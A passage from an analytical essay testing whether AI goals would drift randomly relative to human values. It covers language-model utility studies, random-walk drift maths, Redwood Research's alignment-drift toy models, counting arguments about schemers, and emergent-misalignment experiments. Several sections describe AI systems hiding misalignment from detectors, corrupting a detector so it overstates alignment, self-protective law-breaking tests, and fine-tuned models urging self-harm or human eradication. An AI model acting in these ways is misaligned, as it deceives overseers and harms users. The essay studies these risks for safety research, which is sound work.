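Making the penalty larger doesn't help. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 4 on health, 3 on wilderness and −1,000 on killings. Rescaled to length 1, its goal is about (0.004, 0.003, −1). As the penalty grows, the direction approaches (0, 0, −1), which gives no weight to health or wilderness. To describe an agent that obeys the rule absolutely and also cares about other things, we need one direction for the rule and another for the choices the rule leaves open, and a single cosine cannot summarise both.

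Rules can also concern the agent's own acts. For example, a person may refuse to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. A list of outcomes can represent such a rule if each entry records who did what, but this makes the list much longer and the choice of weights even more arbitrary.

Completeness causes a different difficulty. A student might be unable to choose between careers in medicine and music, even if the medical salary rose by $100. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. It differs from exact indifference, in which any raise would decide the choice. They usually represent the gap with a set of utility lists, and the agent prefers one option to another only if every list agrees. Such an agent has a range of cosines with human values instead of a single one, and the range may include both positive and negative numbers.

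### Do language models have a goal vector?

A finished language model has no written reward function or list of utilities that it must follow, so researchers infer its utilities from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best empirical case for Premise 1 in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions of the world, and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's answers. A Thurstonian model treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve and predicts how often the language model will choose one outcome over another. The fit was better for more capable language models. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest ones. Those models also chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time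 when answering open-ended questions.

Mazeika and colleagues then did what Premise 1 describes by treating each model's utilities as a vector and calculating the cosine between every pair of vectors. The more capable the models were, the more similar their vectors were, which the researchers attributed to overlapping training data.

Fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is a fairly weak test of coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test on some of the same statements. They wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. These figures probably exaggerate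 the disorder, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But they show that a utility function can fit a model's choices well overall despite many local reversals.

A model's preferences also vary with context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, both with no task and while doing tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI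 above six of these when writing a school essay, above two when writing a video script, and above none in the other contexts.

Whether this direction is stable again depends on which outcomes are on the list. Extreme outcomes such as nuclear war keep the overall ranking stable. Among the outcomes about human lives, the rank correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71 across the five models and was 0.42 for one of them. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether context changed a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wanted.

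*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that a model's values are a probability distribution that shifts with context, not a fixed point. That seems a fair description, and it means replacing the goal arrow with a cloud of arrows. A tight cloud would matter little to the geometric argument, because if a model's goals in different contexts all had cosines of about 0.9 with each other, we could still ask whether the whole cloud was nearly perpendicular to human values. A cloud that is wide on the outcomes that affect people is a bigger problem for the argument, because then the model has no single cosine with human values to measure.

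### Whose values?

Human goals are no easier to represent as a single direction. We could average everyone's utilities, but only if they were on a common scale, which von Neumann–Morgenstern theory doesn't provide. Doubling a person's utilities leaves their choices unchanged but doubles their influence on the average. Durand and colleagues warn against scaling everyone's utility vector to length 1 to solve this, because that length is a convention for measuring distances and doesn't show who cares more.

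The theory can identify the goals that respect unanimity. Durand and colleagues prove that a goal preserves every preference a group shares exactly when it is a weighted sum of the members' goals with no negative weights. For two people whose goals are not exact opposites, these sums form an arc between the two goals on the sphere. For a large population, they can cover a wide region.

In the toy world, suppose one person cares only about health, with weights (1, 0), and another only about wilderness, with weights (0, 1). The AI from the first example, with weights (3, −4), has a cosine of 0.6 with the first person and −0.8 with the second. It is perpendicular to the compromise (4, 3), which counts the first person slightly more, but its cosine with the equal compromise (1, 1) is −0.14. So calling this AI perpendicular to human values means taking a position on how much each person counts.

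This objection is much weaker when there are many dimensions and the AI's goal really is random. In ten thousand dimensions, a random direction would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the values of every one of eight billion people, with a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07, however much those people disagreed. Their disagreement is still a reason not to represent human values as a single vector.

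A better objection is that an AI may easily arrive at some human values. "Human values" can mean what individuals want for themselves, the customs of a culture, or the basic rules that let people live together, such as not killing, stealing or assaulting. Personal wants differ across eight billion people, so they don't form a single target. The basic rules are widely shared, and they also seem natural, in that very different civilisations could arrive at them independently. An AI trained on human writing and put to work under human laws would also encounter them constantly. On this view, picturing these rules as a tiny patch on an enormous sphere is a mistake.

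The size of the patch depends on the coordinates. Suppose there are ten thousand outcomes, half of which involve killing. A goal that gives each outcome an independent random utility will almost never rate the outcomes without killing much higher on average, because thousands of separate utilities would have to fit that pattern. If goals are instead combinations of a hundred concepts, one of which is killing, then half of all possible goals count against killing and half count in favour of it, typically with a weight of about a tenth of the goal's length. The half in favour make this version less comforting than it may sound. Still, the objection undermines treating every outcome as a separate dimension, since minds that understand the world through concepts are unlikely to value each outcome independently.

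The objection doesn't show that an AI would follow the rules. People have mostly applied the rule against killing to other people and not to animals. An AI could have a rule of the same form that protected whatever it regarded as a person, but not regard humans as persons.

### Why a network's weights and activations are not goals

The angle between two neural networks' weight vectors is not the angle between two goals. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model's billions of weights can be written as one long vector. People sometimes take the number of dimensions from the length of this vector, and two random directions in a space that large are close to perpendicular.

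Suppose a network scores outcomes, and its last layer contributes 0.01% of the squared length of its weight vector. Flipping the sign of every weight in that layer reverses all the scores, so the new network has exactly the opposite goal, but the cosine between the old and new weight vectors is 0.9998. Conversely, reordering the units inside the hidden layers, together with their connections, leaves every score unchanged, though the new weight vector may be nearly perpendicular to the original.

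Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a piece of text. They change with every input, whereas a goal is supposed to stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues predicted a model's utilities from its activations with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted for that purpose. In larger models, the probe was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. This is good evidence that models represent something like utility internally, and it makes the probe's weights a candidate for the model's goal direction.

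But the goal is the list of utilities that the probe produces, and the probe's weights only specify how to compute that list from the activations. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe reads only the first while another reads only the second. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, yet both probes produce the same list of utilities. Two models may also have different numbers of activations. The angle between their probes is then undefined, but we can still compare their utilities for the same 500 outcomes.

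The n in the 1/√n rule is therefore the effective dimension of the goals, not the number of weights or activations. That dimension could be small even in a huge network.

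## Whether drift would make an AI's goal random

Premise 2, that drift makes an AI's goal direction random, combines the claim that drift carries a goal far from where it started with the claim that the goal is equally likely to end up anywhere. A goal can become nearly perpendicular to its starting direction long before it is random. "Random" also has no definite meaning without a specified probability distribution.

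### A walk that buries the old goal

The simplest model of drift is a random walk. The goal starts as a vector v₀ of n weights, and each step adds to every weight an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation σ. This drift is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction.

The squared length of one step averages nσ². In many dimensions the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other and to v₀, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up, and after t steps the goal has a squared length of about |v₀|² + nσ²t. Its dot product with v₀ still averages |v₀|², because each step is as likely to lean towards v₀ as away from it. Dividing by both lengths gives

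cosine with the starting goal ≈ 1 / √(1 + nσ²t/|v₀|²).

*Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) has a more general formula for walks that start at zero and whose steps can change in size. As the number of dimensions grows, the cosine between the positions at an earlier time s and a later time t approaches √(Hₛ/Hₜ), where Hₛ and Hₜ are the sums of the steps' variances up to those times.

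Suppose n is 10,000 and σ is a thousandth of the length of v₀. Each step is then about a tenth as long as the original goal. The cosine between the drifted goal and the original goal is about 0.71 after 100 steps and 0.10 after 10,000.

The average dot product with v₀ never falls, so this walk adds new concerns without erasing the old one. If the toy world has ten thousand features and an AI starts with the human weights of 4 on health, 3 on wilderness and 0 on everything else, its goal has length 5, so σ is 0.005. After 10,000 steps, each weight has typically moved by 0.5. Health still has a weight of about 4 and wilderness about 3, while the largest of the 9,998 new weights is probably about 2. The AI's goal is now nearly perpendicular to human values, but health and wilderness are very probably still the two things it cares about most.

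How much the old concern matters depends on the choice. If an option moves every feature up or down by one unit at random, the new weights typically shift the AI's score by about 50 and the old ones by about 5. If it affects only health and a dozen other features, health will usually matter more than the rest together. The example depends on the old concern being concentrated in two features. If it were spread evenly over all ten thousand, each weight would start at 0.05, and a drift of 0.5 would far outweigh it.

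A cosine of 0.10 is also ten times the typical size for a random direction in ten thousand dimensions. The lean towards the old goal becomes hard to distinguish from chance only after about a million steps, when the accumulated random movement along v₀ is as large as v₀. Even then, about 84% of AIs that drifted this way would still lean towards their old goal.

### A walk on the sphere

Rescaling the goal to length 1 after every step changes the process if the steps stay the same size, even though a goal's length does not affect choices. In the free walk, the arrow grows to ten times its original length over 10,000 steps, so each new step turns it less than the one before. On the sphere, every step turns it by the same angle, here about 5.7°, and every rescaling shrinks the old concern along with the rest of the goal.

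The continuous version of this walk is Brownian motion on the sphere. *A Central Limit Theorem for a sequence of Brownian motions* (2011) gives its equation, which includes a pull towards the centre equal to (n − 1)/2 times the current position. This pull makes the average cosine with the starting point decay exponentially, as e^(−(n−1)t/2), where t is now σ² times the number of steps. With the same numbers as before, each step multiplies the average cosine by about 0.995. *Local and global expansion in random geometric graphs* (2022) proves that individual walks stay close to this average, typically to within about 1/√n.

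| Steps | Cosine with the start, free walk | Cosine with the start, walk on the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | effectively 0 |

On the sphere, the old goal becomes indistinguishable from noise after about 900 steps, compared with a million in the free walk. The free walk describes an AI whose concerns accumulate, so that a long-established goal is harder to redirect, while the walk on the sphere describes an AI with limited room for concerns, where each new one displaces some of the old. It isn't obvious which is closer to the truth.

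### Shrinking steps, steady pushes and corrections

Drift can also stop early. If each step in the free walk has 1% less variance than the one before, the steps together never add more variance than 100 full-sized steps would, and the cosine levels off at about 0.71. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) found that the paths of two models during training, one of them the image classifier ResNet-50-v2, looked like random walks whose steps shrink exponentially. But those paths are through the space of network weights, so they are only weak evidence about goals.

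Even a small bias eventually outweighs the random part of drift. Suppose each step of the free walk also includes a push in one fixed direction, a hundredth as long as the step itself. The pushes add up in proportion to the number of steps, but the random part grows only as the square root of that number. After 10,000 steps the two are equal, and the goal has a cosine of about 0.7 with the direction of the push. After a million steps the cosine is above 0.99. Over just a few steps, the drift would still look random. Premise 2 can therefore hold over a long period only if drift is almost perfectly unbiased. A slight but steady bias in the training data or in users' feedback would be enough to make it false.

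Corrections hold a goal in place just as effectively. If developers remove 1% of the deviation from v₀ at every step, the corrections eventually balance the random steps, and the cosine stays at about 0.82. However, this requires corrections in every direction. If tests detect deviations in only half of the directions, the goal drifts freely in the other half, and the cosine falls to about 0.14 after 10,000 steps.

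### The alignment drift hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) discuss this problem of incomplete correction in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures.

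They support the hypothesis by comparing an aligned AI to a warm pot in a cold room. Both are in a very specific state, and haphazard changes to the AI's weights or memory should move it to a less specific one, much as the pot loses heat to the room. Developers can counter this drift by selecting against misalignment, but a fixed measure may provide only a limited amount of selection. For example, when developers train a language model for long enough against a fixed automatic grader, the model learns to exploit the grader's flaws.

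Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own analogy. Developers will correct any misalignment they notice, so the AI would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific state. They argue that this could happen only if three things were true: covertly misaligned networks occupy a much larger region of weight space than aligned ones, a path along which training performance stays good connects the two regions, and long training ends up in larger regions more often, wherever it begins. They know of no experiment that has tested these claims.

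Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not establish Premise 2. Drift under selection is not equally likely in every direction, because the developers' tests rule out some directions but not others. The remaining AIs would be the ones that appeared aligned on every test.

Clymer and colleagues also built two toy models, one of which simulates 10,000 AI agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and a fixed trait that determines whether developers could detect this. Developers replace the misaligned agents they detect with aligned ones, which copy their traits from the current population. Alignment in the population falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. Agents that drift quickly soon get caught, and those still aligned after 10 steps are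 mostly ones that tend to take longer than 10 steps to drift. In random-walk terms, selection makes σ shrink. But this works only if the initial population includes enough slow drifters. Otherwise, undetectable misalignment builds up before the drift slows.

The other model represents training with four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and the level of alignment the detector reports, and occasionally nudges actual alignment down. Each time the detector reports a problem, training improves the AI's alignment but also biases the detector slightly toward overstating it. Eventually the detector reports full alignment regardless of the AI's actual alignment, which collapses. When the researchers added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real network might face such a penalty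 if the detector reads internal information that the network also needs for its work. The nudges in this model always point the same way, so they represent a small, steady push rather than random drift.

In a quick experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-instruct on ordinary instruction-following data that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment, then tested whether the model would break the law to protect itself in scenarios written as emails. Its behaviour barely changed. Under similar training, GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, and the researchers could not explain why. They consider the other evidence on drift mixed, and guess that the hypothesis will prove either "inaccurate, or unproblematic".

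### Random according to which distribution?

Even if drift runs long enough to erase the starting point, the geometric argument simply assumes that every direction is then equally likely, and "equally likely" can be defined in more than one way.

A puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox shows why. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line from one side of the circle to the other. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a forum post that applies the puzzle to AI goals, works through three answers:

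- Pick both ends of the line at random on the circle, and the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and the probability is 1/2.
- Pick the midpoint of the line at random inside the circle, and the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question gives no reason to prefer one method over the others. The post concludes that "random" means little unless we know the sampling process.

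The result of random drift also depends on the units. Suppose the toy world measures wilderness in square kilometres, and an AI's weights on health and wilderness drift randomly at the same rate. Every direction eventually becomes equally likely. Now suppose the weights drift at the same rate when wilderness is measured in hectares. A square kilometre contains a hundred hectares, so the weight per square kilometre drifts a hundred times as fast as the weight on health. The AI will almost always end up caring about little except wilderness, for or against, and its cosine with human values of (4, 3) will be close to 0.6 or −0.6. Both kinds of drift are random, and neither is biased towards more or less wilderness.

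Throwing straws at a circle is a physical process, so it produces long lines with some definite frequency. Drift is also a physical process, so a drifting AI would have definite odds of reaching each goal. But those odds depend on how changes to the system affect its goals. There is no reason to expect equal random changes to a network's weights to produce equal random changes in its goals, because changing a few weights can reverse a goal while changing others makes no difference to it.

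Philosophers who study whether AIs would seek power have had to state explicitly which probability distributions over an AI's goals they assume. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies the AI's desires. Desires are "sampled randomly" if all worlds have the same expected number, if each number is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and if the numbers for different worlds are independent. Gallow sometimes also assumes that the numbers for all worlds follow the same bell curve. Subtracting the average and rescaling then makes every direction equally likely, which is exactly the distribution that Premise 3 requires.

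An AI with a random goal would be nearly perpendicular to human values if there were many equally weighted worlds. But Gallow proves that in any choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other, so half the time it would choose the one that is worse for humans.

A real AI could not assign an independent value to every possible world, because no machine could store that many values. Three hundred yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI therefore has to value worlds according to a much smaller number of features, so it will tend to value similar worlds similarly.

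Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less and does not require independence. A randomly generated utility function must come from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability, and the probability that an agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent has no goals.

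The swapping condition alone is enough for a version of Premise 3. It implies that, after subtracting averages, the squared cosine with any fixed goal averages exactly 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of outcomes, just as it does for a uniform direction. But the condition gives a much weaker guarantee against extreme cases. With ten thousand outcomes, it limits the chance of a cosine beyond ±0.5 to 4 in 10,000, whereas for a uniform direction the chance is under 10⁻⁶²⁵. For example, if humans cared about only one outcome and an AI also cared about only one, picked at random, the chance that they agreed perfectly would be 1 in 10,000.

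Tarsney chose these conditions to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. They are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the agent came to exist, but they are not evidence that drift is unbiased among outcomes.

Another possibility is that random goals are mostly simple. Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. Goals with short descriptions, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would then be the most likely, and few of them would mention humans. An AI whose goal doesn't mention humans is strictly indifferent to them in aim, because it gives them a weight of exactly zero, which almost never happens when the goal's direction is chosen uniformly at random.

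This distribution also makes goals about humans much less rare than the geometry suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that referring to humans takes 20 extra bits. Such goals then have a probability of roughly one in a million. If the AI already has a concept of humans that its goal can point to with 10 bits, the probability is roughly one in a thousand. Reversing the sign of a goal takes about one more bit, so cruel goals would not be much rarer than kind ones. A one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI cares about humans, for good or ill, is far larger than 10⁻⁶²⁶.

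### Do most possible goals tell us anything?

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that reward in training would select for capability and leave an AI's goals to chance. The post treats the goal as a free parameter of the system. It also says the goal would change repeatedly, because training keeps replacing the AI's internal machinery with better versions that may store their goals elsewhere.

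This would be a real mechanism for drift. But the absence of pressure on goals does not make every direction equally likely, since the changes themselves can favour some goals. A footnote to the post acknowledges that there may be a bias towards goals with short descriptions. The post mainly claims that developers would have no control over the result, but an uncontrolled goal can still be far from uniformly random.

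*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the most detailed attack on this kind of reasoning. It responds to an argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that many different goals could motivate a schemer, while only a few would make an AI behave well sincerely.

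Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. In the experiment they cite, the network trained on just 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that gets even half of the others right is too small for standard software to compute. The network still learns to add, although someone counting functions would predict that it memorises its examples and fails on new ones.

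Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples and found some that memorised the training data. These networks scored almost perfectly on that data and no better than chance on other data, and they were usually close in weight space to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training still does not produce them, so it cannot be sampling evenly from all the networks that fit the data.

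Belrose and Pope argue that the underlying mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice to be fair. If it were applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it would predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner.

The parody is about training and may not apply to aimless drift, but aimless changes to a network's weights would ruin its skills as well as its goals. An AI could stay capable while only its goals drifted if something kept selecting for capability, or if the AI stored its goal separately from its skills, in what Carlsmith calls a goal slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a goal slot. An all-purpose engine that could serve any goal would have to carry a lot of information it didn't need for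 its present one, so a specialised system would be more efficient. They think an AI learns a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, and that a "goal" is a summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, the training data is the best guide to an AI's goals, and the AI has no separately stored goal that could drift while its skills stayed intact.

Defenders of counting arguments replied that the parody should have counted the programs that implement each rule. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that a simple rule leaves spare bits that can take any value. If every program is 20 bits long, a rule that needs 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs implement it, while a rule that needs 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 do. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, and addition is much simpler than a list of memorised answers followed by nonsense. On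 this account, the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It can still predict misaligned goals, because the simplest goal may not be one that humans want.

Another reply is that the goal could still be random. An AI's specification might define the goal as whatever happens to be in a certain part of memory. This specification is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and it leads to an arbitrary goal. But this reply also assumes that the AI has a goal slot, a separate part of memory that holds its goal.

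A sceptical commenter answered that once simplicity sets the probabilities, the number of possible goals doesn't matter. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet 0.6 is a very good guess. The commenter also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless bizarre goals would have fitted those episodes too. Defenders reply that such a simple agent could not scheme, whereas a much more capable AI could do well in training with any goal.

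I find it telling for Premise 2 that neither side relies on a uniform distribution over goals.

Belrose and Pope expect goals to resemble the training data, so they would be far from perpendicular to human values. Their critics expect simple goals, most of which would ignore humans entirely. The critics' conclusion resembles that of the geometric argument, but they base it on the length of a goal's description, not on the 1/√n rule.

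In the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, one reader defended a weaker position, that although nobody knows the right distribution over goals, friendly goals are rare under almost any distribution that doesn't have detailed information about humans built into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs all the time. The reader's point still has some force for an AI about which we know nothing, but developers build a great deal of information about humans into real AIs through the training text and the feedback.

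### Orthogonal by default?

In a short forum exchange on the same issue, one participant gave a deliberately far-fetched reason not to work on alignment. The participant argued that an AI with inverted human values would do far more harm than an aligned AI would do good, so it would be safer to keep the AI's values more or less orthogonal to CEV, which "happens by default". CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

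Another participant disagreed about what would happen by default. They argued that developers will try to align their AIs anyway, and that obvious techniques will probably work well enough to keep the AIs' goals from being random, but not well enough to be reliable. The first participant objected that trying to align AIs is alignment research. Even if so, that doesn't support the claim about what will happen, because no developer is likely to release a powerful AI without trying to control what it does.

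If the reply is right, drift starts from a goal that has a substantial cosine with human values, and that cosine can keep its sign for a long time. An AI that starts at 0.5 and drifts by the free walk in ten thousand dimensions has a cosine of about 0.05 with human values after 10,000 steps. That is close to perpendicular, but it is still five times the typical size for a random direction, and almost certainly positive. An AI that started at −0.5, perhaps because of a flipped sign in training, would be at about −0.05 and almost certainly still opposed to human values.

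## In which directions the values of language models have been seen to move

Nobody has followed an AI's goals through years of drift, but researchers have measured how further training changes the behaviour and internal activity of language models. If each round of training pushed a model in a new random direction, the changes would be nearly perpendicular to each other, and hardly any would run along the line from good behaviour to bad. But if the changes run along a few directions, drift caused by training is not isotropic, and its effect on a model's agreement with human values depends on which directions they are.

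### Emergent misalignment

Most of the measurements come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in many other situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned (further trained) finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humans. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

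*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training a model on bad examples about one subject can make it misbehave broadly. First, the model may treat the examples as evidence about who is writing. Authors who are reckless about one subject tend to be reckless about others, so the model revises its picture of the author and answers everything differently. Second, training may change weights that happen to serve many purposes, with broad misbehaviour as a by-product. Only the first explanation requires the model to have a direction for good and bad authors before training on bad data.

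### A direction that exists before the bad training

Nadaf looked for such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that carries 5,120 activations from layer to layer for each piece of text. The model wrote an answer and then read it twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and for each domain kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. Four directions span a subspace, just as two directions span a plane.

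The four subspaces were similar. On average, a direction in one of them kept 0.513 of its squared length when projected onto another. The share expected by chance is 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

A large overlap does not show that the shared directions are specific to recklessness, because contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. But Nadaf found that about 82% of the shared reckless–careful subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

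The best evidence that this subspace matters is an experiment in which Nadaf fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data while deleting the component of its activations that lay in the subspace. Without the deletion, another language model judged 27.7% of the model's answers to general questions to be misaligned. With the deletion, it judged no answer to any of 83 test questions to be misaligned. Deleting a random four-dimensional subspace instead left the rate at 27.5%.

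Nadaf also ran the experiment in reverse by adding a vector from the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data. As Nadaf increased the dose, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any dose.

The deletion experiment is hard to interpret. Deleting the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so it may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. A random subspace probably also carries much less of the model's normal activity than the one Nadaf deleted, and Nadaf did not run a control that matched the amount of activity. Deleting the subspace from a model that had already learned to misbehave removed only about a third of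 the misalignment.

All these results come from one model. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) deleted a similar direction during training in models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both. But when they pushed a model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. So even if the direction is real, a model does not simply move along it and stay where someone puts it.

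### The first step of training

Nadaf also measured how training moves the weights at the very first step. The comparison was with the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones:

| Source of the first step | Cosine with the misaligned direction |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.032 |
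| A random direction | 0.000003 |

Every step based on real text leaned towards misaligned answers thousands of times more than a random direction did. Most of this lean has nothing to do with bad intent, since harmless chat leaned that way slightly more than insecure code. Intent accounted for about 7% of the total, measured by comparing insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, and Nadaf does not explain the rest.

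The cosines in the table are all small. Three models gave misaligned answers even though the cosines between their complete weight changes and this direction were five to seven times smaller than the cosine for the first step on insecure code. A weight change can be nearly perpendicular to this direction and still alter behaviour a great deal, as we would expect if angles between weights are not angles between goals.

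### Separate training runs, similar changes

Nadaf compared three published versions of the Qwen model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. After Nadaf removed a common component, the changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90. If training on different bad data moved the model in unrelated directions, the similarity should have been close to the chance level for random directions, 0.014 (1/√5,120).

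Nadaf used a stricter baseline of 0.11, the similarity that random changes to the weights produced after the same treatment. The treatment accounts for part of this similarity, but random changes scored 0.16 even before it. So random changes to a network's weights do not seem to shift its activations equally in all directions, although the shifts are much more varied than those from training on bad advice.

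Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar convergence when they fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model separately on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words, by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If the top fives had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about 1 in 1,000.

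They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. In the financial model, the share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads in the same layers gave an average of 55.3%. The effect was also large in the sports model but smaller in the medical one, where the share fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% after replacing random heads. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

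The changes also carry over from the training topic to other topics. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded how fine-tuning changed a larger model's activations on the training prompts and found the 128 main directions of change. They then reconstructed the changes on unrelated test prompts from those directions, and the reconstructions had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true changes. The model has 5,120 activations at each layer, so 128 random directions would give a cosine similarity of about 0.16.

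Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a model on racist descriptions of faces and found that ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variance in its activations. They conclude that the misalignment is low-dimensional. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they analysed the fine-tuned model's activations, not how these differed from the original model's. The original model's activations might be just as concentrated in a few directions.

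### How many dimensions the behaviour has

Activations are not goals, so it is worth counting the dimensions of behaviour as well. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour:

- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
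- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- false statements of fact
- sycophancy

The results exclude test questions on the training topic. Each shift in behaviour is measured as a fraction of the largest possible worsening, so a rise from 20% to 60% bad answers, which is 40 points out of a possible 80, counts as 0.5.

Each of the eight behaviours got worse on average. If each had been equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others, the chance of all eight worsening would have been 1 in 256. The average shift was 0.23, compared with −0.02 for models fine-tuned on harmless data, most of which paired the same prompts with good answers.

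To see how the behaviours vary together, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shift and put the behaviours on a common scale. They then found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen in turn so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours rose together along it. The effective dimension was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data to break any link between the behaviours. The maximum is 8.

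An effective dimension of 1.63 corresponds to a typical cosine of √(1/1.63), or about 0.78, between the shifts of two fine-tuned models. Eight independent behaviours would give 0.35. The 0.78 is an overestimate because one direction dominates, and the figure is closer to 0.6 if the shifts follow a bell curve. The cosine can have either sign. A negative cosine means that one model moved more than the average for its dataset and the other moved less, not that one improved while the other got worse. The analysis therefore mainly shows that a model unusually prone to one kind of bad behaviour after such training is usually prone to the others too.

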